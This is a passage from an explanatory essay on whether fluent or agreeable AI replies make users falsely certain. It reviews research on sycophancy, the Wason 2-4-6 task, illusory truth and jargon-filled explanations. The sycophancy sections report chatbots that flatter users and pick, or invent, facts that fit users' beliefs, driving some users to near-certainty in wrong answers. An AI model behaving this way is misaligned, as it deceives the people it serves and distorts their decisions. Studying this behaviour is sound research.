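Even with a fairly reliable assistant, the owner became much too sure. A likelihood ratio of 2 justifies a rise in confidence of 17 percentage points, but hers rose by 45. The view also gives her no reason to judge the reply by how strongly it "clicked". That feeling would be further evidence only if she had it more often with right frames than with wrong ones.

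She also doesn't know the two rates. Someone could estimate them by collecting cases whose causes later became clear and counting how often the assistant had offered each frame. But an ordinary user sees only a few replies and rarely learns which were right. The case for trust therefore depends on whether current assistants offer good frames more often than bad ones, and finding that out requires measurement.

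The owner can also trust the frame somewhat and still have reason to check it. With the same costs as before but 52% confidence, switching couriers at once would bring in £1,160 on average, while surveying her former customers first would bring in £2,600 before the price of the survey. The survey is therefore worth £1,440 to her, more than the £1,000 it costs. At 80% confidence, it had seemed worth only £600, so an owner who trusted the reply exactly as much as it deserved would have run the survey that the real owner skipped.

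## The case that agreement, not clarity, creates false certainty

The assistant may choose its frame based more on what the owner already believes than on what is wrong with the shop. Suppose she had written that late parcels were surely driving her regulars away and asked whether other shops had seen the same. The assistant could have answered with five true stories of shops that lost customers to slow couriers. She would probably have felt surer, but if she had blamed her prices, the assistant might have given her five stories about prices instead.

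Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Researchers have measured it in very different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false statements, endorsement of what a user did in a personal conflict, support for a user's politics, and failure to question how a user frames a situation. The last is closest to the owner's case, but the main experiments on how sycophancy changes people's beliefs used other measures.

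Batista and Griffiths compare sycophancy with hallucination and do not discuss clarity. Their argument depends on where the assistant's examples come from, not on how well it writes. If they are right, people can become falsely certain even when the writing isn't clear.

### Examples chosen to fit

The argument builds on a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. As *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes it, Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The experimenter answered only yes or no. Someone who suspected "even numbers that go up by two" would typically try 8-10-12, hear "yes" and feel encouraged. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so 8-10-12 would get a "yes" whether or not the guess was right. Trying 1-2-3 would have taught them more, because a "yes" would have shown that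 their guess was wrong.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing a guess on cases that should fit it is close to the best strategy when the thing people are looking for is rare. It fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, because every case that fits the guess also fits the truth.

Batista and Griffiths ask what happens when an assistant chooses the examples. Suppose that 50 triples fit a narrow rule, "even numbers that go up by two", and 5,000 fit a broad one, "any even numbers". A player thinks the two rules are equally likely. Someone then draws 8-10-12 at random from the triples that fit the true rule. The chance of drawing it was 1 in 50 if the narrow rule is true and 1 in 5,000 if the broad one is, so the triple favours the narrow rule by 100 to 1, and the player's confidence in that rule should rise from 50% to 99%. She can trust this result because, under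 the broad rule, 99 draws in 100 would have produced a triple that refuted the narrow rule.

Now suppose the assistant always picks a triple that fits the player's guess, and she has guessed the narrow rule. The chance of seeing 8-10-12 is 1 in 50 whichever rule is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 50%. But if she believes the assistant drew the triple at random, she will go to 99%, and a second triple of the same kind will take her odds to 10,000 to 1. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly, and her only mistake is about how the assistant chose the triples.

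### Why the average belief stays still

Batista and Griffiths prove this for any set of hypotheses. Let p(h) be a user's belief in hypothesis h after the first clue. She tells the assistant one guess, and the chance that she names a given hypothesis equals her belief in it. The assistant then shows her an example d, which it draws as if her guess were true. She takes it for independent evidence and updates:

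**new belief in h = p(d | h) × p(h) / [sum over every hypothesis k of p(d | k) × p(k)]**

Next, imagine many users who start with the same beliefs. Some name one hypothesis and some another, and each gets an example to match. To find what share of them see a particular example, add up the contributions of all the guesses:

**share of users who see d = sum over every guess g of p(d | g) × p(g)**

This is the same sum as the one in the square brackets, with a different letter. To average the new beliefs, multiply each one by the share of users who hold it. The two sums cancel:

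**average new belief in h = sum over every example d of p(d | h) × p(h) = p(h)**

The last step works because the probabilities of all possible examples under h add up to 1. The average belief stays the same, and it could not have moved towards the truth because the true rule is not in the calculation.

The two number rules illustrate what this average hides. Of 200 players who find the rules equally likely, 100 name the narrow rule and 100 name the broad one. The first 100 all see a triple that fits the narrow rule and become 99% sure of it. Of the other 100, 99 see a triple that breaks the narrow rule and become certain of the broad one. The last player happens to see a triple that fits both and becomes 99% sure of the narrow rule. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 50%, but 101 players are now almost sure of it and 99 have ruled it out. Everyone has become much more confident,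 and about half are wrong. Most will name the same rule in the next round and receive another example that fits it.

If the assistant instead ignored the user's guesses and drew its examples from the true rule, each example would count for or against a hypothesis according to how probable the hypothesis had made that example. Over many examples, the user would come to favor the hypothesis that predicted them best, and if the true rule were among her hypotheses, her belief in it would approach 100%.

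The proof holds even if the user has no wish to be right and doesn't ignore bad news, but she must be unaware of what the assistant is doing. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who suspect it. In each round of their model, a user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question and a chatbot looks at two facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, and may invent it. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

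Two remedies helped, but neither was enough. A chatbot that could report only true facts misled fewer users, but it still misled more than an impartial one because it could choose which facts to report. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic also did better, but they remained at risk when between a tenth and half of its replies were sycophantic, because they reasonably still treated it as somewhat informative. The truthful sycophantic chatbot did more harm to these users than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection among true facts is harder to detect. The same could be true of frames, which also leave things out without stating anything false.

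### Three rounds with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people, who played a version of Wason's game with an assistant built on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones. In each of three rounds, participants were shown a triple rather than proposing their own, typed their guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The first triple was always 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers are even. The researchers gave the assistant different instructions for each of five groups.

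| What the assistant showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random triples of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Even triples that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Even triples that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In the fifth group, the assistant had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about which triples to show, and 11.8% found the rule.

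The default assistant had no instruction to agree with users, yet its users did about as badly as those whose assistant deliberately confirmed their guesses. The default group also ended up badly calibrated. The random group's confidence fell by 57 points, so it must have started at 57% or higher. Since everyone began with the same triple, the default group probably started about as high, which would put its average final confidence above 60%, when only about 6% had found the rule.

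The fivefold gap between random triples and the default comes from an exploratory comparison. A comparison planned in advance, between triples that confirmed a guess and triples that broke it, found discovery rates of 8.4% and 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). A gap at least that large would turn up about one time in seven even if both kinds of feedback were equally good. The planned comparison of confidence gave a much clearer result. Even among people who never found the rule, those who saw confirming triples gained 10.5 points of confidence, while those who saw disconfirming ones lost 15.8. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agreeable examples inflate confidence than that they prevent discovery.

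One of the researchers' examples suggests why random triples helped more than triples chosen to prove people wrong. If a participant guessed "goes up by two", the assistant might show 2-8-14, which rules out that guess but still rises in equal steps. The participant could then move to another rule that is too narrow. A random triple such as 40-6-18 rules out many narrow rules at once. If this is right, people learn most from examples unrelated to their guess, as the proof also implies.

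More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming triples, perhaps because random triples were more frustrating. The difference probably doesn't explain the main results. If the people who left the random group had not changed their confidence, the group's average would still have fallen by about 48 points. If the same share had given no final guess, and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would drop only from 29.5% to about 25%.

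The typical participant finished the study in under six minutes and had little at stake. The study also tested examples, not frames. "A trust problem" gives the owner no new case to learn from, so the proof does not apply to it directly. A frame might still have a similar effect if it led her to look for late parcels and count each one she found as confirmation. She would then be selecting the examples herself, as Wason's participants did.

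### Facts, praise and tone

Agreement can mean showing people only the facts that suit them, or telling them how right they are. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by the psychologist Steve Rathje and colleagues, compares the two. Across three experiments, 3,285 people talked briefly with chatbots, mostly about divisive political issues. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o, which validated or challenged their views on gun control, or had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used a newer model and three other political topics. In the third, which had 1,183 participants, some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots offered facts, while the others only validated or disagreed.

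After talking to agreeable chatbots, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. In the third experiment, the one-sided facts caused most of this effect, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. An owner might therefore like an assistant for its compliments but become more certain because of the stories it picks. People also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased, the same mistake the user makes in Batista and Griffiths's proof. But gun control has no correct answer to score people against, so researchers can't show that the added certainty is false, the way they can with certainty about a number rule.

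Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had found the writer at fault in every post, but the models affirmed what the writer had done in 51% of cases. In three experiments with 2,405 people in total, participants received replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their side of a personal conflict. On a seven-point scale, those who received endorsement felt more in the right than those who received disapproval, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in two experiments with imagined conflicts and by 1.04 points after live chats about a real one.

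One of the experiments with imagined conflicts also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect how right people felt. This somewhat supports the idea that what a reply endorses matters more than how it sounds. But it is weak evidence about the effect of clarity, because a machine-like reply can be as easy to follow as a warm one.

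The comparison replies in these experiments expressed disapproval of the participant, so part of each gap may come from people becoming less sure of themselves. The researchers had reason to leave out a neutral version, since they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. An assistant that works within the user's framing of a problem, without praising it or adding any facts, may therefore still appear to endorse it.

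### When agreeable advice still informs

An owner deciding whether to consult an assistant needs to know how well she would decide without one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people who had advice with people who had none. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary assistant, talked to a more sycophantic one, or went straight to their decision.

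Of the considerations the ordinary assistant raised, 62% supported the way the user was leaning. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect, but its users still ended up no further apart than people who had talked to nobody. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the ordinary assistant to drive people apart.

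This is probably because the other 38% of the considerations told people something they had missed. In decisions with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.14, so people had at least some reason to feel surer. Batista and Griffiths's proof describes an assistant that offers only examples made to fit the user's guess. If the owner had asked about late parcels and received five stories about couriers and three about prices, the selection would still have been biased, but she could have learned from it.

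The default GPT-5.1 raised confidence in the number game, but Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. The harm from ordinary agreeableness seems to depend on the task, and especially on whether the assistant's replies contain anything besides support for the user's guess.

### Separating agreement from clarity

Two hypothetical assistants show how this view differs from Nguyen's. The first writes flat, clumsy prose, but every example it gives supports whatever the owner suspects. If agreement is the problem, she should still become too sure. Nguyen would expect the clumsy writing to leave her less satisfied and more inclined to keep looking. The second writes beautifully but chooses its frames and examples without regard to her suspicions. Nguyen would worry that she will stop looking too soon, while Batista and Griffiths's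 argument gives no reason to expect false certainty, as long as the examples reflect the truth.

That condition matters because an assistant can ignore the owner's opinion and still be useless, for example by telling every shop that it has a trust problem. Chandra and colleagues simulated a similar chatbot, which invented facts at random regardless of what the user believed. It also led some users to false certainty, though usually fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did.

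None of these experiments compared a clumsy, agreeable assistant with a fluent, independent one. Even the number game results fit both views, because triples that match a guess are easier to make sense of than random ones. Nguyen could therefore attribute the difference in confidence to how well participants felt they understood the rule. Everyone also played exactly three rounds, so the experiment could not measure who would have stopped looking early.

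Real conversations often combine agreement and clarity. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of people who had developed delusional beliefs and found that 36.3% of the chatbots' messages summarised the user's own words. A good summary makes an idea clearer and also seems to endorse it. These were extreme cases, but people with ordinary problems ask for summaries too.

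The original shop reply does not easily fit the view that agreement creates false certainty, because the owner mainly suspected price and the assistant told her that price was not the problem. Agreement could still explain her reaction in a less obvious way. Cheng and colleagues count a reply as sycophantic if it contradicts what users say but tells them what they hope to hear, as when someone admits a mistake and the model assures them they did the right thing. The owner set her own prices, while a courier carries most of her parcels, so the reply may have pleased her by shifting the blame to someone else.

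She could check this by describing the fall in orders in a new conversation, without mentioning her three suspicions or that she chose the new prices. If the assistant offers a different frame this time, its first one was probably a response to her and not to the shop. If it offers the same frame, and another owner in her position who saw only this second conversation became just as sure, agreement with her suspicions could not explain that owner's certainty.

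## Does easy reading make claims seem true?

Nguyen's argument rests partly on experiments in which people believed statements more readily when the statements were easy to take in. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s. Repeating a statement reliably makes people more likely to believe it, but printing it more clearly has a much weaker effect, and perhaps none. Neither kind of experiment closely matches someone reading an AI reply once, in the same clear print as everything else on the screen.

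The question is difficult partly because "fluent" can refer to several qualities of a text. The shop reply was legible, with short, common words in clear print. It was coherent, because the idea of trust let the owner connect late parcels, slow emails and missing customers. It also sounded confident, with no "perhaps" before the diagnosis. Someone could change each quality without changing the diagnosis, by setting the reply in pale grey, breaking it into disconnected remarks, or opening with "I'm not sure, but". The best-known experiments varied only the print or how often people saw a statement, and they used single trivia statements, which have hardly any structure to vary.

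### From a feeling to a verdict

In the usual explanation, which Schwarz sets out, people feel that a statement is easy or hard to process, then infer why, using everyday theories about how minds work, such as the theory that familiar things are easier to take in. They judge the statement based on that inference. Which theory comes to mind depends on the question they are trying to answer, so the same feeling of ease can make a statement seem familiar in a memory test and true in a quiz. People can also attribute the feeling to the wrong thing. When Song and Schwarz printed instructions for an exercise routine in a hard-to-read font, readers expected the exercise itself to be hard.

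People can correct the inference if they notice where the feeling comes from. Once they realise that a text is hard to read only because of its font, the difficulty no longer affects what they think of its subject. They can also learn from experience whether to trust ease. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, had 88 students judge 56 obscure statements shown in strong or weak colour contrast. Feedback after each judgment implied to one group that the legible statements were the true ones, and to the other that legibility was no guide. Across this and four further experiments, people relied on legibility more when it had seemed reliable before. The owner rarely learns which of an assistant's diagnoses were right, so she has had no such training.

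Schwarz also mentions in passing a general finding that people cut their search short once they have a satisfying explanation, which is close to Nguyen's claim. But the experiments on ease and truth measured what people believed or how sure they were, not whether they stopped searching.

### What repetition does

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked students how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. The statements included a true one, that lithium is the lightest metal, and a false one, that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. The students came back twice, at two-week intervals, and rated some of the same statements again, mixed with new ones. Their belief in the repeated statements rose, whether those statements were true or false, while their belief in the others stayed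 the same.

Many researchers have since replicated the finding. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, with wide variation between studies. As a rough guide, if people accepted half of a set of new statements, an effect of that size would lead them to accept about 64% of them when they saw them again.

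False resolution concerns confidence as well as belief, and repetition affects both. *The illusory certainty* (Stump, Voss and Rummel, 2024) reanalysed two earlier experiments and added a third, with 247 participants in total. People first sorted statements into categories such as geography or biology. Ten minutes later they judged 30 of these statements and 30 new ones as true or false, rating their confidence from 1 to 6 after each judgment. A week later they did the same with other statements. The researchers chose statements that most people would have to guess at, such as "Spanish is the official language in Angola".

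Having seen a statement before apparently made people surer of whatever they concluded about it. It raised their confidence by about 0.7 to 0.9 points when they judged the statement true, and by about 0.2 to 0.4 points when they judged it false. If repetition only made statements seem true, people who rejected a familiar statement should have felt less sure of rejecting it. The effect weakened over the week, but it did not depend consistently on whether the statement was true. Repetition therefore raised confidence without improving discrimination, in the sense used for the owner's twenty diagnoses.

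An owner who reads one reply has not had this kind of exposure, but a long conversation might provide it if the assistant mentions "trust" in every answer. Schwarz describes an experiment in which people watched a recorded group discussion and then estimated how many others would share an opinion voiced in it. Their estimate was 57% after hearing the opinion once, 72% after hearing it from three speakers, and 67% after hearing it three times from one speaker. An assistant that keeps repeating its own frame could therefore make it seem like common opinion, although the experiment measured estimates of agreement among people and did not involve AI.

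### Knowledge and attention as protection

Knowledge protects people from false claims less than one might expect. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repeating a statement makes people believe it more, even when it contradicts what they know. They explained this with a model in which people first rely on how easy a statement feels, and consult what they know only if it does not feel easy.

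*Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) compared that model with one in which people check their knowledge first and rely on ease only when they find nothing. The two models explained the existing data about equally well, so the researchers ran two experiments, with 324 participants, under conditions that could distinguish them. The results favoured the knowledge-first model. If that model is right, people are better protected on subjects they know than Fazio and colleagues thought. But on a question the owner can't yet answer, ease could influence her under either model.

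Attention to accuracy protects people more clearly. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, showed people 60 claims about invented brands. They labeled some claims as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. After about a minute of arithmetic, participants rated the truth of those claims and of 60 new ones. The 527 people who had only read the claims at first rated the familiar ones as truer, and the labels made no significant difference. The 519 people who had to rate the truth of each claim on first reading later rated familiar and new claims as equally true.

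Bell and colleagues think that people who judge a claim when they first meet it sometimes remember their verdict, so they have less need to rely on how true the claim feels. In an earlier study by Nadarevic and Erdfelder, the repetition effect returned after a week, so this protection may not last. Remembering a verdict also doesn't make it more accurate. If the owner had paused to ask whether the assistant was right, and decided that it was because "trust" fitted so well, she could have kept relying on that verdict for the rest of the conversation.

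### Legible print

Repetition makes a statement quicker to read, but people may also remember the statement or think they heard it from a reliable source. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) isolated ease of reading by changing only the colour of the print. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, in colours that were either easy to read (blue and red) or harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about half the time, which is chance level, and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often than chance.

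The difference was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. By the same rough guide as before, that would raise acceptance from 50% to about 55%. This gives some sense of scale for a reader whose confidence rose from 35% to 80%, although acceptance and one person's confidence are different quantities.

Even the small effect is now in doubt. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments that showed people statements in high or low colour contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they were no more likely to believe them. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect of contrast looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

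Aktepe and Heck also tested whether legibility influences belief when a clear statement unexpectedly follows several unclear ones. An earlier study had found that it does, and Schwarz argues that people notice changes in ease more than a steady level of it. This matters for AI because someone who brings an assistant a muddled thought and gets back a tidy sentence experiences a broadly similar change. Aktepe and Heck found no effect of the switch, but they varied colour, so a sudden gain in coherence might still influence belief.

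Legibility is a poor explanation of what happened in the shop, because the owner's emails, her courier's invoices and her rivals' websites are also in clear print.

### Does difficulty make people think?

If easy reading encourages people to stop thinking, harder text might make them think more. In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues reported apparent evidence for this. They gave 40 people maths problems with a tempting wrong answer, and those who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved more of them. The result became famous and suggested an easy remedy for overconfidence.

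Later experiments did not support the finding that hard-to-read fonts help people solve problems. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, covering more than 7,000 people. Hard-to-read fonts slowed people slightly but had no effect on how many problems they solved. There was also no benefit under particular conditions. Collins points out in *The study that just won't die* that even participants with higher IQs did not benefit, and that the original study was the only one of the 17 to show an effect.

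Hard-to-read print has not helped people learn, either. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* describes a meta-analysis of 25 articles, with 3,135 participants, in which such print had no effect on recall. *Demotivated, but still attentive* reports an experiment in which hard-to-read fonts made people less motivated to read but did not change how well they understood a text or how often their minds wandered.

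One experiment did find that a difficult font helped people notice an error. Song and Schwarz warned people that some questions might be faulty, then showed them the question about Moses in either a clear or a difficult font. With the clear font, 88% missed the error, compared with 52% with the difficult one. Spotting a wrong name is a different task from solving a maths problem, so a difficult font could help with one and not the other. But the original maths result also looked convincing until others failed to repeat it.

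These failures weaken a simple version of the first view, in which people stop thinking when reading is easy and start when it is hard. They do not refute Nguyen, who never claimed that hard-to-read print makes people reason well. The failures also rule out the easy fix of giving the assistant a clumsier layout. That would annoy the owner, and there is little reason to expect that she would then check the courier's records.

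### Coherent structure

Coherence is the quality that most resembles a good frame. Schwarz reviews research on juries and reasoning which found that people accept information more readily when it fits a wider story. Coherent stories are also easy to process, so people can use the feeling of ease as a quick test of coherence.

Stump and colleagues build their account of confidence on this idea. They ask readers to compare two false statements, one calling the California Condor the world's largest bird of prey and the other saying the same of the California Sparrow Hawk. Both name a region, a bird and a size, but people associate great size with condors and not with sparrows or hawks. The statement about the condor should therefore feel easier and truer, and people should be surer of it. They also quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that confidence depends mostly on the quality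 of the story people can tell, even if they have seen little. The researchers' own experiments did not vary coherence directly. They inferred its influence from people usually being surer when they had judged a statement true.

Some experiments more closely resemble what a frame does. In one that Schwarz cites, merely mentioning a topic, such as the body temperature of a hen, made people more likely to accept a specific figure for it later. A frame also introduces a topic before anyone makes a claim. After reading about "a trust problem", the owner might more readily accept that late parcels drove her regulars away, just because the subject was already on her mind. In another experiment, seeing a portrait of the singer Nick Cave made people more likely to agree with the claim shown with it, whether the claim was that he was alive or that he was dead. A word like "trust", which fits all three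 of the owner's suspects, might likewise make any of them easier to believe.

Coherence is harder to study than print. The colour of a sentence has nothing to do with whether Osorno is in Chile, so any effect of colour is a mistake, but some of the influence of coherence is justified. A fair test would therefore need to give people equally coherent explanations, only some of them correct, and measure whether they became surer of the correct ones, which none of the trivia experiments could do.

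### A confident tone

Listeners are less likely to believe a fact when the speaker says "um" before it. The "um" makes the sentence harder to follow, but listeners may doubt the fact because they infer that the speaker is uncertain. In *The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences*, Bibyk, Fazio and Watson (2020) found a similar effect on belief when the speaker delivered sentences smoothly but with the rising pitch of someone who is unsure.

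Between people, that reasoning is often sound, since speakers tend to hesitate when they don't know. It is less safe with an assistant's written reply, which contains no stumbles unless the model writes them in. The owner may have taken the lack of hesitation as a sign that the assistant had good grounds for blaming trust, when it would have written just as smoothly without them. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how well a model's wording matches its accuracy, which we can't learn from experiments with human speakers.

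If tone affects belief through an inference about the speaker rather than through ease of reading, the owner would only need a reply that marked which part was a guess, not one that was harder to read. In Bibyk and colleagues' experiments, a hesitation lowered listeners' belief only in the sentence that contained it.

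## Do empty explanations satisfy people?

The experiments on ease and truth could not test the coffee shop owner's feeling that she understood why her regulars left, because a trivia statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" explains nothing. Psychologists have studied the feeling of understanding separately and found that people often think they understand how something works until they try to explain it, and that people can be satisfied by explanations that give no reason. Such explanations are the closest that laboratory studies come to a frame that adds no information, although the experiments mostly concern zippers, diseases and other things that science has already explained.

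### Rate, explain, rate again

Most people would say they know how a zipper works. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested such claims in 2002. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, including zippers and can openers. Next, they wrote out how four of the items worked, with each step causing the next. They then answered a question that required understanding the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again on the same scale.

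People rated their own understanding lower after they tried to explain how something works. They had overestimated it, a tendency called the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion depends strongly on the kind of knowledge. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that Rozenblit and Keil found no illusion for procedures, such as cooking pasta, and a much weaker one for facts and stories, such as capital cities and film plots. The owner's question is about cause and effect, where the illusion is strongest.

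Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, later looked for the illusion in people who use AI predictions. When their supervised participants wrote down what they had understood, the average rating fell by 0.65 points on a similar seven-point scale. Chromik and colleagues also list Rozenblit and Keil's reasons for the illusion. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen, and they rarely practise explaining complicated things. They cannot tell when an explanation is complete as easily as they can tell when they have named a capital. They also tend to assume that if they can name the parts of a system, they know how the parts work together. The owner, for example, can name parcels, customers and trust but may not know how one led to the other.

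People may also answer an easier question than the one asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio works. They may then mistake being able to use a device for knowing how it works. The owner could likewise mistake her competence at running the shop for knowing why people stop buying from it.

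If the owner tried to write the steps down, she might start with a late parcel, then an annoyed customer, then an order placed somewhere else. She would probably notice that she doesn't know whether the missing customers were annoyed or now buy coffee elsewhere. But Rozenblit and Keil's procedure tests how well people understand a mechanism, not whether they have picked the right one. The owner could explain perfectly how late parcels drive customers away even if hers left because of the price.

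### Words in place of a reason

A business owner who asks why customers ignore her newsletter might hear that they have "inbox fatigue". The phrase restates the problem without giving a cause, yet it sounds like an answer. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, and separately Hemmatian and Sloman, studied labels that people accept as explanations. Weisberg and colleagues studied a similar effect in explanations that include irrelevant neuroscience.

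Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, review earlier studies in which technical terms made explanations in mathematics, neuroscience and other sciences more satisfying, especially when the explanations were poor or circular. The extra length does not fully account for the effect, and even a made-up word that merely labels something can produce it. Some researchers think people infer from a label that there must be an underlying cause, or that a community of experts understands the matter.

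Other studies had found that jargon makes explanations worse because people understand them less well. Cruz and Lombrozo suspected that the two groups of studies had used different kinds of explanation, so they ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. One topic was why some candy sparks when crushed. The circular explanation was that crushing the candy can produce visible light, which only repeats what needs explaining. A second version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light consists of electromagnetic waves. The complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar builds up static electricity, which discharges and releases energy that the candy absorbs and gives off again as light.

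Adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction by 0.68 points, less than half the difference between circular and complete explanations, which were tested in separate experiments. Adding jargon to complete explanations had no clear effect on satisfaction and made them harder to understand. When jargon replaced plain words instead of being added to them, people found even the circular explanations harder to understand, but still found them more satisfying than the plain versions.

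People here were more satisfied with a text that they themselves rated as harder to understand. This complicates the idea that people feel they understand something because it is easy to read. It is less of a problem for Nguyen's argument, which concerns the feeling of understanding and not ease of reading alone, but it means an assistant could produce some of that feeling without writing clearly.

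### How jargon fills a gap

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice when a circular explanation leaves something out, but assume that an unfamiliar term supplies it. One of their examples links scented candles to bladder cancer through "base excision repair mechanisms". A reader who has never heard of these can still see that some step must connect candles to cancer, and assumes the term names that step. A complete explanation has no such gap for jargon to fill.

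They tested this by asking people to what extent each explanation had gaps. Jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, but had a weaker effect on complete ones. The effect also appeared with invented terms, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis". Those words have no meaning, so knowledge of the terms cannot explain the effect. Cruz and Lombrozo repeated the result with circular explanations formatted as social media posts.

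In the experiments with invented words, the drop in perceived gaps statistically accounted for the whole rise in satisfaction. This fits the researchers' account but does not prove it, because the same people gave both ratings, and someone who liked an explanation may have been generous on both. The researchers also considered whether jargon works by making the writer seem expert. Jargon did make writers seem more expert, but it did so for both complete and circular explanations, so this effect cannot by itself explain why only the circular ones became more satisfying.

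Better evidence comes from two experiments that made people notice the gap. In one, participants rated an explanation before and after trying to answer a question that required information found only in the complete version. In the other, participants wrote their own explanation of the same thing between the two ratings. They also predicted how good another person would think their own explanation was. Cruz and Lombrozo's estimates imply the following advantages for circular explanations with jargon over those without it.

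| What people rated | What they did between ratings | Advantage of jargon before | Advantage of jargon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation they read | Tried to answer a follow-up question | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Satisfaction with the explanation they read | Wrote their own explanation | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Expected quality of their own explanation | Wrote their own explanation | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |

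Both tasks reduced the effect of jargon on satisfaction by about half, so people who had just failed to fill the gap still preferred the explanation with jargon. The tasks reduced the effect of jargon on confidence more. Before writing, people who had read jargon were considerably more confident that they could explain the matter than people who had not, but most of that difference was gone afterward.

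People mostly left out the jargon when they wrote explanations. Among 374 participants who wrote good-quality explanations, only 22.3% of the explanations that followed a text with jargon contained any. Another 421 people rated the explanations that kept the jargon 0.92 points higher than those written after a plain text. Explanations that followed a text with jargon but left it out were not rated significantly higher than those written after a plain text, though their writers had expected them to be better.

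Participants in every group underestimated how highly others would rate their explanations, although Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that jargon would make people overconfident. Jargon instead made them worse at telling their good explanations from their poor ones. Among people who later failed to reproduce the jargon, predictions made before writing had no reliable relation to the ratings others gave, and a relation appeared only once they had written something. The researchers call this calibration, but it is closer to discrimination in the sense used for the owner's twenty diagnoses. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

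Cruz and Lombrozo think satisfaction with jargon can be rational. A patient who reads that a drug blocks a particular enzyme may know nothing about enzymes, but can reasonably take the word as a sign that biochemists understand the details. In several of their experiments, jargon made people more willing to defer to experts, which is often wise.

### How far a frame resembles a label

"A trust problem" can easily become a circular explanation. If the only sign that customers lost trust is that they stopped ordering, the owner has only given their leaving another name. She can avoid this by finding other signs of lost trust, such as complaints, or customers who began asking for tracking numbers before they left. Like a circular explanation, the frame also leaves out any step between the shop's conduct and the fall in orders.

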